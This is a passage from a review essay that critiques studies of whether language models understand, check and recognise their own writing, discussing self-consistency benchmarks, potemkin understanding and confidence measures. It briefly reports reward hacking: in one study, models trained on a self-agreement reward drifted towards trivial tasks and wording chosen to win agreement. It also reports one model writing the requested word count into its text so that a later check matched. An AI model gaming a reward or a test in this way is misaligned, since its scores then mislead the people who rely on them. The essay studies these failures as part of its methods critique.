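| Gemma | 48% | 0.93 |
| Llama 2 | 24% | 0.88 |

Asking the models to reason step by step in both sessions lowered the maths scores of six of the seven. GPT-3.5 fell from 0.58 to 0.35 and Llama 3 from 0.14 to 0.02. Reasoning usually helps with maths, so these drops would be puzzling if the score measured understanding. A possible explanation is that reasoning helped the models notice that their problems did not have the planned answers. But reasoning may also have changed the problems they wrote, so the scores alone are not enough to confirm this explanation.

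Testers have to measure the lean towards "yes" or "no" separately for each model and each kind of question, because models don't always lean towards "yes". In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) had 15 models list five words they associated with a target word, then asked them in another session which words from a set they had listed. The models claimed far too many. The best of them, o4-mini, was right 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But when Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, turned two-way choices about English legal texts into yes-or-no questions, all five models he tested leaned towards "no". Four of them also said "no" more often when asked "Do you disagree?", where "no" meant agreeing.

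### When two mistakes match

Open-ended questions, such as "How many words are there?", avoid the problem of a model tending to answer yes, but its answer can still match the original request because of two errors. Tan and colleagues checked the real length of every paragraph. GPT-4 wrote the requested number of words in 8 of 100 paragraphs and later counted the words correctly in none. It scored 0.03 because in three paragraphs it wrote the wrong number of words and then miscounted them as the number requested.

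They then added a sentence to both prompts telling the model to assume it was an expert in counting. GPT-4's score rose from 0.03 to 0.19, but the share of paragraphs with the right length fell from 0.08 to 0.01, and the share it counted correctly stayed at 0. In all 19 matches, GPT-4 had written a paragraph of the wrong length and then miscounted it. Mistral's score rose from 0.00 to 0.63 because it had started writing the requested number into the text, as in "This paragraph, my friends, consists of precisely 58 words." In the fresh session, it could read the number instead of counting. None of Mistral's 100 paragraphs had the right length, so the numbers it repeated from the text were false.

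Tan and colleagues noticed that the expert prompt improved neither writing nor counting, and they left the explanation for later work. They still list expert prompts among the things that usually improve self-knowledge. This is correct under their definition of self-knowledge, which shows how much that definition differs from a model being right about itself.

Leaving the original request in the conversation has a similar effect. It raised GPT-4's word-count score from 0.03 to 1.00, and the score was still 0.95 when Tan and colleagues inserted about 7,000 tokens of irrelevant text before the question. GPT-4 could repeat the number from the request instead of counting. If it met the requested length about as often as before, roughly 92 of its 100 matching answers gave the wrong word count for its paragraph, and counting correctly would have scored 0.08.

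The other models varied widely:

| Model | Fresh session | Request left in view | With irrelevant text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Gemma | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Mistral | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Qwen | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Tan and colleagues compare the drops for GPT-4 and Gemma to human forgetting, and call GPT-4 the most humanlike because it lost less, but they did not test any people. They suggest that irrelevant text seemed to help GPT-3.5 and Qwen because of stochastic resonance, an effect in which noise makes a weak signal easier to detect, but they offer no evidence for this. GPT-3.5's rise is small enough to be chance, though Qwen's is probably too large for that.

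### The attention explanation

Tan and colleagues also looked for the cause of the failures inside five of the models. They examined attention, which lets a language model give more weight to some earlier tokens than to others. They reasoned that a person who has to use the word "river" exactly five times would keep some attention on that word while writing, and they asked whether models do the same.

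For each paragraph in the repeated-word task, they took the 15% of tokens with the highest attention scores for the keyword and counted how many were the keyword itself. The attention measure was the smaller of this count and the requested number, divided by the larger. If the request was for five uses and the keyword appeared four times among the top tokens, the measure would be 0.8. They then compared each model's average measure with its self-knowledge score.

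| Model | Self-knowledge score | Attention measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Mistral | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Gemma | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

The gap shrinks as the score rises, and Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the better models work more like people. But the attention measure barely changes with performance, from 0.31 for the worst model to 0.35 for the best. If it had been 0.35 for all five models, the gap would still have fallen from 0.25 for Qwen to 0.04 for Llama 3, because the scores rise towards 0.35. The pattern would therefore appear even if attention had nothing to do with success. The two columns also measure different things, since the attention measure gives partial credit and the self-knowledge score does not. And a comparison of five models with no human data could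 not establish much about people.

### Training a model on its own questions

If models write problems that they later get wrong, training on those problems might improve the models. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on maths problems the models had written, once with answers that people had corrected and once with the models' own unchecked answers, then tested them on GSM8K.

| Training data | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
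|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.72% | 71.38% | 24.11% |
| Own problems, corrected answers | 79.80% | 71.42% | 24.91% |
| Own problems, unchecked answers | 78.58% | 71.23% | 25.32% |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so Llama 3 solved about 41 more after training on corrected answers and about 25 more after training on unchecked ones. Scores in this range have a standard error of a little over one percentage point, so the first gain is suggestive evidence of improvement and the second is weak evidence. GPT-3.5's gain from corrected answers was less than one problem. Llama 2 solved only about five more problems with unchecked answers than with corrected ones.

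Llama 3 also improved when it trained on corrected problems written by GPT-3.5 (78.47%) or Llama 2 (78.13%). It scored about 1.3 points higher with its own problems than with GPT-3.5's, which is too small a difference to conclude that a model learns best from what it wrote itself. Tan and colleagues tested the models' maths after training but do not report whether their self-knowledge scores changed, so the results only show an improvement in maths.

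Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, trained models directly for agreement among their own judgements. The models proposed tasks that they predicted they could or could not do, then judged eight times whether they could do each one. The reward was the share of the eight judgements that matched the majority, whether or not the majority was right. The models soon exploited this by drifting towards tasks that were very simple or needlessly complex, and towards wording that made agreement likely, such as mentions of generating images, which a text-only model can reliably judge to be beyond its abilities. Kale and Dhami had to filter such tasks out.

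Despite this, the training seems to have helped. After 30 rounds, agreement between Llama 3.1 8B's answers when writing a task and when judging it had risen from 34% to 43%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of target questions a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct, rose from 56% to 63% on SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions from outside the project. The second gain matters more because a model can't raise its SelfAware score by choosing easier questions. But people decided which SelfAware questions have no answer, so the gain shows that the model got better at spotting unanswerable questions in general, not that it learned its own limits.

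### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published an exact rerun of the seven tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One of its twelve tests uses only multiple-choice questions that the model has already answered correctly. The model edits a question so that none of the original options is right, adds "none of the above" as an option, and then answers the edited question.

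GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 after correction for guessing, which means it chose "none of the above" about 30% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 chose it about 45% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 77%. A model picking at random among the five options would choose it 20% of the time. These low numbers suggest that stronger models still have the problem, but the published standard errors imply that each of these models was tested on only 9 to 14 questions. The mistake could also lie in either editing the question or answering it. Mancoridis and Hitzig reviewed 20 outputs from across their tests by hand and found that all had followed the instructions, but they did not check every edited question for an option that was still correct. Choosing such an option would be right but would count as a failure.

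Ten of the other tests are yes-or-no questions, and the matching answer is again always "yes". To correct for guessing, Mancoridis and Hitzig subtract 0.5 from the agreement rate and divide by 0.5. Random guessing, which has an agreement rate of 0.50, then scores 0, but a model that always says yes still scores 1.00. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that separating a tendency to say yes from consistency needs more work. The models did not say yes to everything, since when they had written a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning, they agreed that the reasoning was incomplete only 46% of the time.

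They also found that models with higher agreement scores repeated more of a set of physician-confirmed medical mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions. Within a single model, agreement on a topic did not predict mistakes on that topic. Much of this link across models depended on the incomplete-reasoning test. Still, choosing a medical assistant by highest agreement would not have been safe.

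In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write tasks they considered feasible and tasks they considered infeasible. The models then attempted or declined 400 tasks of each kind. Because there were equal numbers of each, a model that attempted everything would match its earlier judgments only half the time. The best result was an 80% match. This does not support the paper's conclusion that models misjudge their abilities at least 20% of the time, because Kale and Nadadur did not check whether the models could do the tasks. They also counted it as a mismatch when a model called a task infeasible both times but for different reasons.

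The two kinds of reversal are reported separately, which is more informative than a single score. When tasks tested the limits of expertise or computing ability, most reversals were cases where a model wrote a task as feasible and then declined it. With ambiguous tasks, most models did the opposite and answered questions they had written to be too vague to answer.

Another design uses the model's own behaviour as the answer key. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had models predict, for example, whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. They then asked each model to change the person's details so that it would give the opposite prediction, and tested the new details in a fresh session. A match between the intended and actual predictions shows that the model was correct about its own behaviour, not just that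 two of its answers agreed.

With no other restriction, the models' changes worked 97% of the time on the income data. When the instructions asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate fell to 36%. The models did so well without this restriction partly because they chose easy cases. When asked to turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house allowed, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. Any test in which a model writes its own questions has this weakness, because the model can do well by writing easy ones.

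Models are not good at writing questions that they will get wrong, either. Ezra and colleagues asked each of their models for a multiple-choice question that it would probably fail. One small Llama model offered "What is the capital of France?" and explained that it might choose Berlin. It answered correctly, as nearly all the models did with their own questions, so they had underestimated what they could answer. None of them wrote a question that is easy to set but hard to solve, such as one asking for the factors of a large number.

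### What a better test would report

Some of Tan and colleagues' findings are still valid. They counted the words themselves and found that the models they tested could not write paragraphs of a set length or count the words afterwards. The many mismatches also show that the models' checking was often inconsistent with their writing.

Their broader conclusion, that a model "does not really understand its generated content", needs evidence that a model's trouble is related to having written the content itself. In the one comparison that bears on this, they showed each model computer science questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, had it write similar questions with answers, and asked it to solve the questions it had written.

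| Model | Benchmark questions | Own questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Mistral | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Gemma | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Qwen | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Four models did worse on their own questions than on the benchmark's and three did better, and the average is 0.53 in both columns. The comparison is rough because the benchmark's answers come from people, while a model's own answer key may contain mistakes and its questions may be easier. Still, it doesn't suggest that these models had special difficulty with their own questions.

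A corrected version of the test would report several numbers in place of one:

- how often the generated text met the request, according to a program, a reference work or a person;
- how often the validator accepted correct texts, and how often it accepted wrong ones;
- for open answers, how often the validator was right, and how often two errors happened to match;
- the same figures for texts of similar difficulty by other writers.

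The second item needs enough correct and wrong texts. GPT-4 wrote only 8 paragraphs of the right length, too few to estimate how often it would recognise a correct one. A tester could make more by adding or deleting a few words, which would leave each paragraph almost entirely the model's own. With equal numbers of correct and wrong texts, the share judged correctly is (h + 1 − f) ÷ 2. The good judge from the earlier example would score 0.90, and the model that always says yes 0.50.

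The comparison with other writers' texts matters most for claims about self-knowledge. If a model judged its own texts less accurately than equally hard texts by other writers, one cause could be that it tends to repeat in the second session the mistake it made in the first.

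## Other tests of whether a model understands what it writes

Tan and colleagues' score depends on how well a model writes, how well it judges and how readily it says yes. Other researchers have designed tests that hold some of these factors constant. These tests differ mainly in what the model sees at the second step and in how the right answer is determined.

| First step | Second step | What settles the right answer |
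|---|---|---|
| The model answers a question | It chooses among answers that others wrote | The dataset |
| It writes a passage, which people check | It answers a question with the passage in view | The dataset |
| It writes right and wrong answers on request | It judges them | The request |
| It explains a topic and writes questions about it | It answers them without the explanation | The model's own answer key |
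| It defines a concept | It applies the concept to new cases | Experts, researchers or a program |
| It writes examples and non-examples of a concept | It judges them | The request |

### Writing, choosing and reading

West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, also started from Feynman's remark. They proposed that when a model and a person write equally well, the person will understand that kind of writing better. They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 13 datasets of tasks such as continuing a dialogue, summarising a news article or answering a common-sense question.

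The two models wrote answers, and crowd workers marked them right or wrong. Separately, the models and the crowd workers each tried to pick the right answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them, and on 7 of those, both models did.

People chose from the same lists, so the result can't be explained by choosing being harder than writing for everyone. But the people who chose were not the people who wrote, because the human writing score came from the datasets' reference answers. The study therefore shows that good writing was weaker evidence of skill at choosing in these models than in people. It doesn't show that the models misunderstood anything they had written, because it never showed them their own answers again.

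For two of the tasks, West and colleagues varied how obviously wrong the incorrect options were. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the other options were clearly off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. If there were five or fewer options, guessing would have done at least as well. People stayed accurate throughout. A writer can produce a good summary by sticking to safe statements, but rejecting a bad one requires finding the false detail.

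In another experiment, West and colleagues did show the models their own text. For example, a model wrote an article to fit a one-sentence summary, then read the article and picked the best summary from a list. West and colleagues kept only passages that people had judged correct, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from the reading than from the writing. This improves on Tan and colleagues' procedure. Both models still made frequent mistakes. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one.

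West and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people would answer questions about their own passages almost perfectly. The studies of people rejecting their own arguments make this doubtful for hard material, though it's plausible for simple questions about a story they have in front of them. The assumption matters less than it seems to, because crowd workers answered questions about the models' passages more accurately than the models did. This is good evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read less well than people. But it doesn't show that the models had special trouble with their own passages, because they weren't tested on similar passages by other writers.

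The study also covers images, but one system drew the pictures and a different one answered questions about them, so the image results aren't evidence about self-knowledge.

### Agreement between answering and checking

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, and "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) used this example to introduce a measure of how well a model's answers agree with its judgements. If the measure only counted how often a model approves its own answers, a model that always says yes would get a perfect score, as with Tan and colleagues' yes-or-no tasks.

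Li and colleagues repaired this for arithmetic by asking the model for a correct answer and an incorrect one, then having it judge them. A consistent model accepts the answer it meant to be right and rejects the one it meant to be wrong. Let a be the share of answers meant to be right that the model accepts, and b the share of answers meant to be wrong that it accepts. With equal numbers of each:

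agreement = (a + 1 − b) ÷ 2

A model that always says yes has a = b = 1 and scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

For other tasks, such as rewriting a sentence to be funnier, they asked the model whether the original or its rewrite was funnier. They shuffled the order of the two texts, so a model that always picks the first option also scores 0.5. But shuffling can't remove every shortcut. If the rewrites are usually longer than the originals, a model that always picks the longer text will look consistent.

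GPT-4's agreement was 95% on trivia and 94% on style, but 76% on arithmetic and 52% on a task that required writing consistent with a persona's beliefs. Its average of 75.8% was slightly below GPT-3.5's 79.1%. Alpaca-30B, an open model, averaged 59.9% and scored within four percentage points of chance on four of its six tasks.

These scores still combine writing with judging. Suppose the model produces a right answer in a share g of the cases where it tries to, and a wrong answer in a share w of the cases where it tries to. As before, h and f are the shares of right and wrong answers that it accepts. If those rates don't depend on what the model was trying to write, then:

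a − b = (g + w − 1) × (h − f)

The first bracket measures how well the model writes right or wrong answers on request, and the second measures how well it judges them. If either is zero, agreement falls to chance. Agreement can also be high when both are negative. A model convinced that Sydney is the capital of Australia will offer "Sydney" as its right answer and "Canberra" as its wrong one, then accept Sydney and reject Canberra, so its agreement is perfect even though all its answers and judgments are wrong.

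Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca-30B on the cases where its answers and judgements agreed, without telling it which were true. Agreement rose from 60% to about 93%. More importantly, answer quality improved by roughly 15% and judgement accuracy by about 6%, and neither measure depended on agreement. When a model's answer and its judgement agree, both are more likely to be right, so agreement can be useful for filtering training data even though it doesn't prove that any one answer is right.

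### When a right answer is merely rare

A model can also seem inconsistent because it gives a different right answer a higher probability. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested many candidate answers, including ones the model did not write. For each, it compared how likely the model was to write the answer with how strongly the model favored "yes" when asked whether the answer was right. A small Gemma model favored "yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". For olives, it ranked "fruit" as the most likely continuation but answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

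The olive case is a real contradiction. The poodle case need not be, because "dog" is a more natural way to finish the sentence. In July 2026, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, proposed a correction. They compare the probability of an answer when the model has to give a right answer with its probability when the model has to give a wrong one. Here is how that might work for the request "Name a noble gas", with invented numbers:

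| Answer | Probability when asked for a right answer | Probability when asked for a wrong answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.40 | 0.004 | 100 |
| Oganesson | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 |
| Hydrogen | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

If we look only at the first column of numbers, the model seems to rate hydrogen, a wrong answer, above oganesson, a right answer that people seldom mention. The ratio ranks helium and oganesson equally, with hydrogen far below them.

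Rodriguez and colleagues derive the ratio from an idealised speaker who never gives an answer that it believes is wrong when asked for a right one, or the reverse. For such a speaker,

odds that the answer is right = ratio × r

where r compares how readily the speaker picks the answer in the two situations, given that it believes the answer fits the request. If an answer's rarity affects both situations equally, r is 1 and the ratio is all that matters. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure r, and that real models are not ideal speakers.

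The correction removed much of the apparent inconsistency before any training. One version, which takes less compute, divides by the text's general probability. On instruction-following tasks, it raised the correlation between one Gemma model's writing scores and its judgements from 0.16 to 0.44. It also raised the AUROC of the writing scores, which measures how well they separate right responses from wrong ones, from 0.58 to 0.81. On programming tasks, however, it lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22, which contradicts the paper's statement that both versions of the correction helped on every task.

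Training models to make the two scores agree raised the correlation by up to 27 points more than the best earlier method, without making the judgements less accurate. Rodriguez and colleagues did not show that this training improved the answers a model would actually give. Many of the candidate responses came from other models, so the study measures agreement between two ways of using a model, not a model's understanding of its own text.

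### Explaining a topic, then answering questions about it

A student who has written a good explanation of a topic should be able to answer questions about it after putting the explanation away. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025), in *Explain-Query-Test*, applied this idea to five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview:

1. The model writes a detailed explanation of a concept, such as graph theory.
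2. With the explanation in view, it writes multiple-choice questions and marks the correct options.
3. Without the explanation or the marks, it answers the questions.

Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro took 20 concepts from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. Each concept had five original questions and three rewordings of each, for a total of 20. The models often scored well below their MMLU-Pro results, especially in subjects where those results were high, such as biology and psychology. They concluded that the models could explain concepts better than they could comprehend them.

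The scoring method may account for much of the drop. A question in this test can have several correct options, and the printed example has ten options, five of them correct. If an answer counts only when it selects exactly the right set, a model that judges each option correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, will get 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of such questions right. The same knowledge would usually earn a much higher score on a test with one correct answer per question.

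The answer key is another weak point, because the model writes it and nobody checks it. One option in the printed example reads "Concepts like cycles and paths are fundamental to understanding graph connectedness". GPT-4o marked it as correct and later selected it, so the item counted as a success. But a graph is connected if there is a path between every pair of points, whether or not it contains cycles. A solver who knew this might reject the option and be marked wrong. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro say that the test measures consistency even where the explanations or questions contain mistakes. That is reasonable for a consistency test, but it weakens the conclusion about comprehension.

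They also propose the test as a way to rank models without an outside set of questions. Its scores correlated with MMLU-Pro scores at 0.361, which the first version of the paper called strong and the revised version calls moderate. At that level, one set of scores accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other. The published p-value is consistent with a calculation over about 65 model-subject pairs, so part of the correlation may come from some subjects being easier for every model, which would not help rank the models.

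The rewordings allow a separate check on stability. For each question, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro count the different answers that the model gives to the four wordings:

consistency = 1 − (number of different answers − 1) ÷ 4

The paper describes 0 as the score when every answer is different, but with four wordings the formula gives 0.25. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.97 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.85, or about 1.1 and 1.6 different answers per question. So some of Gemini's mistakes may reflect sensitivity to wording or chance variation rather than a stable misunderstanding.

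Because the model can't see its explanation at the last step, this design tests what it can recall and work out about a topic, not whether it can read its own text. The model still has the weights that produced the explanation, so it might do better if it could write the explanation out again before answering. Testing this would help distinguish knowledge the model lacks from knowledge it fails to use.

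### Defining a concept, then using it

Teachers often accept a good definition as a sign that a student understands a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked when this inference works, and gave three definitions:

- An interpretation of a concept is a rule that sorts every relevant text into valid and invalid. Only one interpretation is correct.
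- A keystone is a minimal set of questions that no person with a mistaken interpretation would answer entirely correctly.
- A model has potemkin understanding if it answers a keystone correctly but has a mistaken interpretation. Each case that it then gets wrong is a potemkin, after the sham villages of the same name.

Let f* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that people hold. A set of questions S is a keystone if no interpretation in F other than f* matches f* on every question in S. Whether a set of questions is a keystone therefore depends on the mistakes people make.

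Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams written for people are valid tests of a model's understanding only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways that people do. For example, a haiku has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose that everyone who misunderstands this believes either that the middle line has eight syllables or that any three-line poem is a haiku. Then asking whether a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is a haiku is a keystone question, because everyone who is mistaken will say yes. A model could correctly say no and still accept a five-line poem, a mistake that nobody in this example makes.

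Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins in 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, using a definition as the keystone. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to judge whether examples fitted a concept, produce their own examples under extra constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The potemkin rate is the rate of wrong answers among concepts the model had defined correctly. For classification, where guessing would be right half the time, the researchers doubled this rate.

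| Task | Potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The doubling makes 1 mean "no better than guessing", which is sensible for a single task. But it makes classification look like the models' worst task, even though it had the lowest share of wrong answers. The conference version gives 0.44 as the overall classification rate, although its figures for the seven models are the same and average 0.55.

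In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it offered "soft" to rhyme with "out". It correctly said that the two words don't rhyme when asked whether they do.

The most serious criticism in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding even in people. The post also criticises the lack of a human baseline and suggests that the doubling inflates the numbers. However, it mistakenly halves all three rates, although Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the classification rate.

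Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the worry about definitions. In a simulation, they required a model to define a concept and classify up to four examples correctly, then measured whether it could answer ten further questions. The score rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four examples. They call the gain modest, but the score more than doubled, and the standard is demanding. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

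They also argue that the tasks are not too hard for people, citing selected mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. This is convincing for rhymes, but less so for some other tasks. For the bias questions, three psychologists voted on whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and the majority decided the answer. If the vote was split, a model was marked wrong for giving the minority answer. Comparing each psychologist with the other two would have given a rough human error rate.

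The extra constraints also make the generation results harder to interpret. In game theory, a model might have to construct a game with a given equilibrium in which every payoff is a different number. A model that understood the equilibrium but repeated a number could fail just like one that did not understand it. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every such game theory task for the concepts they had defined, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never failed when writing examples of biases.

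Despite these objections, even a 27% error rate on simple yes-or-no classifications shows that a correct definition from one of these models was weak evidence that it could apply the concept. To support the stronger claim that no person would show this combination of right and wrong answers, researchers would need to ask people to define the same concepts and classify the same examples.

### Two automatic measures that disagree

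A model could answer questions about a concept wrongly because it has a stable but mistaken interpretation, such as believing that haikus have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or because it has no stable interpretation. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts, then judge in separate queries whether each was an example of the concept. Their incoherence score is twice the rate at which a model's judgement differs from what it was trying to write, so a model with a stable but mistaken interpretation would score 0.

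Mancoridis and colleagues also built a procedure that needs no expert labels. When a model answers a question from the MMLU benchmark correctly, it writes five related questions and answers them. It then alters each answer to introduce a subtle error, and judges both the original and the altered answers. The potemkin rate is again twice the rate of unexpected judgements, and they present it as a lower bound. The percentages in the table are the disagreement rates before doubling.

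| Model | Incoherence | Potemkin rate ("lower bound") |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.03 (1.5%) | 0.66 (33%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 (2%) | 0.50 (25%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 (4.5%) | 0.86 (43%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 (6.5%) | 0.38 (19%) |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 (6.5%) | 0.82 (41%) |
| o1-mini | 0.16 (8%) | 0.66 (33%) |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 (9.5%) | 0.82 (41%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 (30.5%) | 0.36 (18%) |
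| GPT-4o | 0.64 (32%) | 0.46 (23%) |
| Overall | 0.22 (11%) | 0.62 (31%) |

Of the nine models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the highest incoherence but are among the three with the lowest potemkin rates. The correlation between the two rankings is about −0.36. The LessWrong post notes that the models trained for extended reasoning are more coherent but don't have lower potemkin rates, and asks whether anyone can explain this.

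A likely explanation is that the wrong items are much harder to detect in the second procedure. With equal numbers of items meant to be right and wrong, both measures equal 1 − (a − b), where a is again the share of items meant to be right that the model accepts, and b is the share of items meant to be wrong that it accepts. For incoherence, o3-mini's a − b is 0.97, so it accepted nearly all of its examples and rejected nearly all of its non-examples. For the potemkin rate, a − b is 0.34, which could mean that it accepted 90% of the original answers and 56% of the altered ones, or 40% and 6%.

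A non-example can be obvious, since any twenty-line poem is a non-example of a haiku. For the altered answers, the model is told to introduce a subtle error, so a model that disguises errors well makes its own job as judge harder and may score worse. The judge is also told to accept an answer only if all of the reasoning is correct. Finally, one procedure uses 32 fixed concepts, while the other uses questions based on a broad exam benchmark.

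Publishing a and b separately would show whether the judges were too lenient or too strict. Having each model judge the same set of altered answers would show how much of the difference comes from how well the alterations were disguised. Until someone does this, the potemkin rates are a poor basis for ranking the models.

The argument for calling the rate a lower bound is that a model that rejects its own answer has made a mistake, either in the answer or in the rejection. The procedure misses the mistakes a model makes when it accepts its own wrong answer, so the true rate of mistakes must be at least as high as the rate of disagreement.

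One of their examples fits the argument. Claude correctly wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It then rejected this statement when judging it, so the mistake was in the judgement.

The reasoning works for mistakes in general, but not for potemkins in particular:

- A mistake need not be a misunderstanding of the concept. A model can slip in its arithmetic, or write a question too vague to have one right answer.
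- A model may have guessed the original MMLU question, which has four options. It would then have passed no keystone, and its later mistakes would not be potemkins by definition.
- A model that tries to spoil an answer may leave it correct. Accepting that answer is right, but counts as a disagreement. This is a failure to write a convincing error, which is a different skill from understanding the original question.

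The doubling also makes the published figure of 62% a lower bound on twice the rate of mistakes, not on the rate itself. An overall disagreement rate of 31% supports the claim that at least 31% of the items involved a mistake of some kind. If 40% of the items involved a mistake, 31% would be a valid lower bound, but 62% would be far too high.

Mancoridis and Hitzig's 2026 study is the closest to a rerun on newer models, but it used different consistency tests, so it can't show whether the potemkin rates have fallen.

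### Errors in one's own reply

Unlike these studies, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) keeps a mistake the same and varies only whose it appears to be. It places the error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then has to continue. The 14 models tested were open models without training for extended reasoning. They often corrected the error in the user's message but continued without correcting it in their own reply. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and reports an average blind-spot rate of 64.5%.

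The design keeps the difficulty of the error constant, which the comparison between benchmark questions and a model's own questions could not do. But Tsui inserted the errors and the models had not made them, so the experiment measures the effect of where an error appears, not who wrote it. It also can't explain the failures in Tan and colleagues' fresh sessions, because the tester pasted the model's text into the user's message, and Tsui's models were good at finding errors there.

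Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind-spot rate by 89.3%, so the models could usually make the correction once prompted to stop. The blind spot therefore doesn't show that they failed to understand what was wrong. Similarly, in earlier studies that West and colleagues cite, models found invented references and missing details in their own output when asked to check it. Tsui suggests that the blind spot comes from training on example answers that rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction.

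As with Trouche and colleagues' participants, changing the apparent author can reveal a mistake that would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Recognising one's own text

A model that can pick out its own writing has some accurate information about itself, but it may not understand the writing. A simple program that counts common words could learn to identify one model's prose without understanding any of it. Similarly, a person may recognise her handwriting in an old page of shorthand that she can no longer read. The reverse can also happen, as when she understands an old essay but doesn't remember writing it.

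*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5% of the time. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson and colleagues, 2024) found no general ability of this kind. The models it tested tended to pick the answer they judged best, regardless of who had written it. A model that usually prefers its own style could therefore appear to recognise its own work without doing so. A fair test needs texts of similar quality by different writers.

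A model's ability to recognise its own writing can still affect tests of understanding. Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own summaries also rated them more favourably. This favouritism would raise the score in a test that counts only how often a model approves its own answers. In a balanced test like Li and colleagues', it would make the model accept more of both its right and its wrong answers. If both rates rise equally, a − b stays the same.

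## Whether models know which facts they know

A model can recognise a text as its own without knowing whether the text is true. To know which facts it knows, it needs confidence that tracks whether its answers are right. Researchers test this by measuring the model's discrimination and calibration.

Models sample their words, so one right answer can be luck. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, therefore asked a model each question 30 times and measured how well it knew the answer by the share of right answers. But guessing can also produce a high share. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three-quarters of the time if the question is "Name a composite number between 1 and 100".

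### Six ways to measure confidence

The table applies six common methods to the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" The results are invented.

| Method | What the tester does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | Offers Monroe, Jefferson and Adams as options A, B and C, and reads the probability of each letter | B: 0.85 |
| P(True) | Shows the model an answer it gave earlier, asks if it is true or false, and reads the probability of "true" | "James Monroe": 0.10 |
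| P(IK), for "I know" | Shows only the question, and reads a number from an extra output trained to predict success | 0.90 |
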